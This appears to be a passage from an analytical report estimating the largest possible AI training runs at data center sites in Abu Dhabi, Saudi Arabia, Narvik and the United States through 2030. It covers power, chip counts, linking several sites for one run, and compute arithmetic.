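No leading AI developer has publicly committed to training a model in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, but it may not become a tenant. In September it paused its plans to lease the site after the war damaged similar facilities in the region, according to ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of a Financial Times report.

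Many of the chips that serve users could also sit idle at night, since most people within 2,000 miles of Abu Dhabi live in nearby time zones. A large training run couldn't easily use those chips, because it needs the same ones day and night for months. They would suit smaller experiments better.

In Saudi Arabia, xAI has come closest to a training commitment. It plans to use a first cluster of about 18,000 chips partly to train future Grok models, but that cluster would draw only 35 MW. Al-Saad has no announced user. At Narvik, Microsoft hasn't said that it will train a leading model on the chips it is renting.

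The calculations below assume that one run gets half of a site in the low case and all of it in the high case. The high case is possible for a few months if a single tenant controls the site. The same shares apply to American sites, which are also used for other work. For Abu Dhabi, even half may be too high, since the tenant could use the whole campus for serving customers.

### Training one model at several sites

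The UAE may spread the later phases of its campus across the country, so the largest possible run there could depend on linking sites. Each site would hold a full copy of the model and exchange weight updates with the others after every training step.

For a model with 2 trillion weights, the corrections take up about 4 terabytes. If five sites combine them efficiently, each site has to send:

2 × 4/5 × 4 TB = 6.4 TB per step

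Suppose each step takes five seconds of calculation, as in Epoch AI's 10 GW scenario, and the exchange may add at most 5%, or a quarter of a second. Each site then needs a connection of about 205 terabits per second. One pair of modern optical fibres carries very roughly 25 terabits per second each way, so eight or nine pairs would be enough. A single land cable can hold hundreds of fibres.

Distance adds very little. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 km per second, which gives these one-way delays:

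- 50 km: 0.25 milliseconds
- 300 km: 1.5 milliseconds

The exchange among five sites takes eight hops in sequence. If every hop were 300 km, each would take 1.5 milliseconds, and the signals would spend 12 milliseconds travelling in total, or about 0.2% of a five-second step. Chips that split a single layer of the model between them exchange results many times within each step, so a delay of 1.5 milliseconds per exchange would be far too long. Those chips have to be at the same site, which means each site must be large enough to hold a complete copy of the model. A site of 100 MW or more should easily be large enough.

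Developers can also have sites exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google researchers, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites share their accumulated changes. Exchanging every 100 steps cuts average traffic by a factor of 100, but the copies diverge between exchanges, so combining them can make the model slightly worse. Google tested the method on a model with 12 billion weights, which is weak evidence about a model more than 100 times as large.

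Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, works even better across distant sites. Some sites can be used solely to generate attempts, and they need only an occasional copy of the new weights. A developer that does more of its training this way has less need for a single giant site.

The best evidence from a large run probably comes from Google, whose technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes training in lockstep on several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data center. Google didn't give the distances, and some of its data centers are close together, so this may not be a test of long links. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,000 km apart, to work on the same training job, but it hasn't published the results of a full-size run. Epoch AI says linking whole campuses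 is uncommon and has been demonstrated only at scales below the largest runs.

In the UAE, Fujairah on the east coast is less than 300 km from Abu Dhabi, so nearly any two practical sites would be closer together than Microsoft's. A dispersed network there could very plausibly train one model synchronously, though slightly more slowly than a single site.

The harder problems are finding a tenant and withstanding attacks. One company would have to lease several sites and fill them with similar chips. If the sites trained in lockstep, a drone strike on one of them or a cut cable would stop the whole run until the operator restarted it without the affected site. With five equal sites, the rest of the run would then take 25% longer. With a method like DiLoCo, the other four could keep training without interruption. Each site would still need at least two separate cable routes. Because the sites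 would have to exchange data, the operator also couldn't use a strict limit on outgoing data to defend against theft.

### The assumptions for each date

The table gives the IT power available at the largest site in each place, before applying the share. It assumes a PUE of 1.4 in the Gulf and 1.1 at Narvik. Each Nvidia GB300 needs 1.9 kW, and each chip that arrives in 2027 or later needs 3.1 kW.

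| Site and date | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abu Dhabi, end of 2026 | 0 MW, both buildings still in commissioning | 68 MW, all 35,000 chips approved for G42 running |
| Abu Dhabi, mid-2028 | 200 MW, next two buildings in commissioning | 600 MW, four more buildings running |
| Abu Dhabi, end of 2030 | 800 MW, last two of ten buildings late | 2,000 MW, a second gigawatt beside the first |
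| Saudi Arabia, end of 2026 | 1 MW, Humain's cloud in September | 15 MW, with the next 14 MW of chips |
| Saudi Arabia, mid-2028 | 50 MW, the size of the contractor MIS's first order | 100 MW, one large building |
| Saudi Arabia, end of 2030 | 110 MW, no chips beyond the known approval | 1,000 MW at Al-Saad, with new licences |
| Narvik, end of 2026 | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| Narvik, mid-2028 | 100 MW, three buildings under contract | 210 MW, from 230 MW of supply |
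| Narvik, end of 2030 | 210 MW | 470 MW, from 520 MW of supply |
| Largest American site, end of 2026 | 1,246 MW, Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW |
| Largest American site, mid-2028 | 2,000 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Largest American site, end of 2030 | 3,000 MW | 6,400 MW |

Buildings are the tightest limit for Abu Dhabi in 2028. Telecompaper reports that Khazna is only now mobilising for the next phase. The high case assumes Khazna starts four buildings in December 2026 and finishes them in 16 months instead of 18, which leaves two months for commissioning. The two power projects dedicated to data centers could support about 1.4 GW by then if both are finished, and the companies on Washington's approved list face no published limit on chips.

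The high case for 2030 needs more to go right. A tenant would have to sign up in 2027 for a second gigawatt, and Khazna would have to start building early in 2028. The first of those buildings would open in mid-2029, and at the pace of Amazon's expansion in Indiana, the rest would follow by the end of 2030:

680 MW a year × 1.5 years ≈ 1,000 MW

Two gigawatts of IT power would need 2.8 GW of supply. The dedicated projects provide 2 GW, so the state utility would have to find another 0.8 GW, about a third of the capacity of the new Taweelah C gas plant. The government would also have to keep the second gigawatt of IT power near the first or link the two well.

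Saudi Arabia's range for 2030 is wide mostly because its chip supply is uncertain. Humain and its customers would need about 320,000 chips at 3.1 kW each to use a gigawatt, nine times the number in Humain's known approval. At Narvik, power supply is the tightest limit. The calculation treats Nscale's 230 MW and the possible 290 MW extension as total supply, so the results are slightly too low if Nscale meant IT power. Quebec would do no better, since a single site there could have about 330 MW by the end of 2030 even if it got all the growth that Hydro-Québec expects for new data centers.

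The American figure for late 2030 is the least certain. The low case allows for only modest growth after Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin reaches 2,263 MW in 2028, because new gas turbines are so hard to get. The high case continues the slower growth rate of the planned sites, a doubling every 20 months:

2,263 MW × 2^(30/20) ≈ 6,400 MW

Developers are at least planning at that scale. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports on a campus that would cover even the high case if about two-thirds of it were running by then. SB Energy develops projects in the United States.

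### The largest run by date

With half of each site in the low case and all of it in the high case, the power available to one run is:

| Host | End of 2026 | Mid-2028 | End of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abu Dhabi | 0–68 MW | 100–600 MW | 400–2,000 MW |
| Saudi Arabia | 0–15 MW | 25–100 MW | 55–1,000 MW |
| Narvik | 0 MW | 50–210 MW | 105–470 MW |
| Largest American site | 620–1,250 MW | 1,000–3,000 MW | 1,500–6,400 MW |

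The ranges for Abu Dhabi and the United States don't overlap in 2026 or 2028. They overlap in 2030 only because the comparison sets a run using the whole Abu Dhabi site against one using half the American site. The middle of the Abu Dhabi range is also less likely than the range suggests, because without a tenant for the second gigawatt, the site will have about 1 GW at the end of 2030, of which one run could use 500 MW to 1 GW.

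That would still be a very large run. Epoch AI projects about 2.02 million H100-equivalents for the first gigawatt. At 30% of peak speed, 100 days of training would perform:

2.02 × 10^6 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 10^28 calculations

This is about 100 times the 10^26 that Ostrovsky gives for a recent run by a leading developer. In 100 days, the first 200 MW alone, with a projected 253,000 H100-equivalents, could do about 13 times as much computation as that run. So Abu Dhabi could train powerful models without overtaking the United States.

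Comparing sites by power also understates what a late-opening site can do, because it gets newer chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents on 1,750 MW at that site in late 2028. That is about 2,900 per megawatt, over 40% more than the early-2028 projection for Abu Dhabi. If Khazna fills its later buildings in 2029, they could have chips at least that good. American sites that open in 2029 and 2030 will have them too, so newer chips would help Abu Dhabi catch up with older American sites but not with the newest one.

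### What would put a foreign host ahead

For Abu Dhabi to lead in mid-2028, American companies would have to divide their sites into surprisingly small pieces. Against Abu Dhabi's best case of 600 MW, the largest run at Fairwater Wisconsin would have to get less than:

600 MW ÷ 2,263 MW ≈ 27% of the site

For Abu Dhabi to host the largest run, the other big American sites would have to be divided between runs almost as finely. Epoch AI expects two of them, Hyperion in Louisiana and QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, to have at least 3.5 million H100-equivalents each by the start of 2028. If the owner of any of these sites assigned half of it to a single run, that run would be larger than any Abu Dhabi could support.

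By the end of 2030, the share of a site that a single run gets matters more. If the largest American site stops at 3 GW and Abu Dhabi reaches 2 GW with a single tenant, Abu Dhabi would host the larger run whenever the American run got less than two-thirds of its site. An AI company could train in Abu Dhabi and serve its American customers from sites at home. This would reverse the arrangement the sponsors have described and put the company's most valuable model where it is hardest to protect.

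If both places assign the same share, Abu Dhabi would need more than 3 GW at one site or across well-connected sites. It would have to find tenants for another 2 GW within about two years and roughly double the planned power supply for data centers. Alternatively, the American build-out could stall, but because Fairwater Wisconsin alone should pass 2.2 GW in 2028, a stall would require cancelled projects as well as a shortage of new ones.

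Better methods for linking sites wouldn't help the UAE to lead, because the total power that one company controls would then matter more than the size of its largest campus, and American companies are much further ahead in total power. The UAE could combine its dispersed sites, but Microsoft could combine Fairwater Wisconsin with its Atlanta site for about 2.9 GW, and SpaceX plans to have about 13 GW in 2027.

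A tenant in Abu Dhabi could also make up for less power with more time. A nine-month run at 1 GW performs as many calculations as a three-month run at 3 GW on the same kind of chips. But nine months is about the longest run that makes economic sense, and a competitor with 3 GW could finish three runs of that size in the same period.
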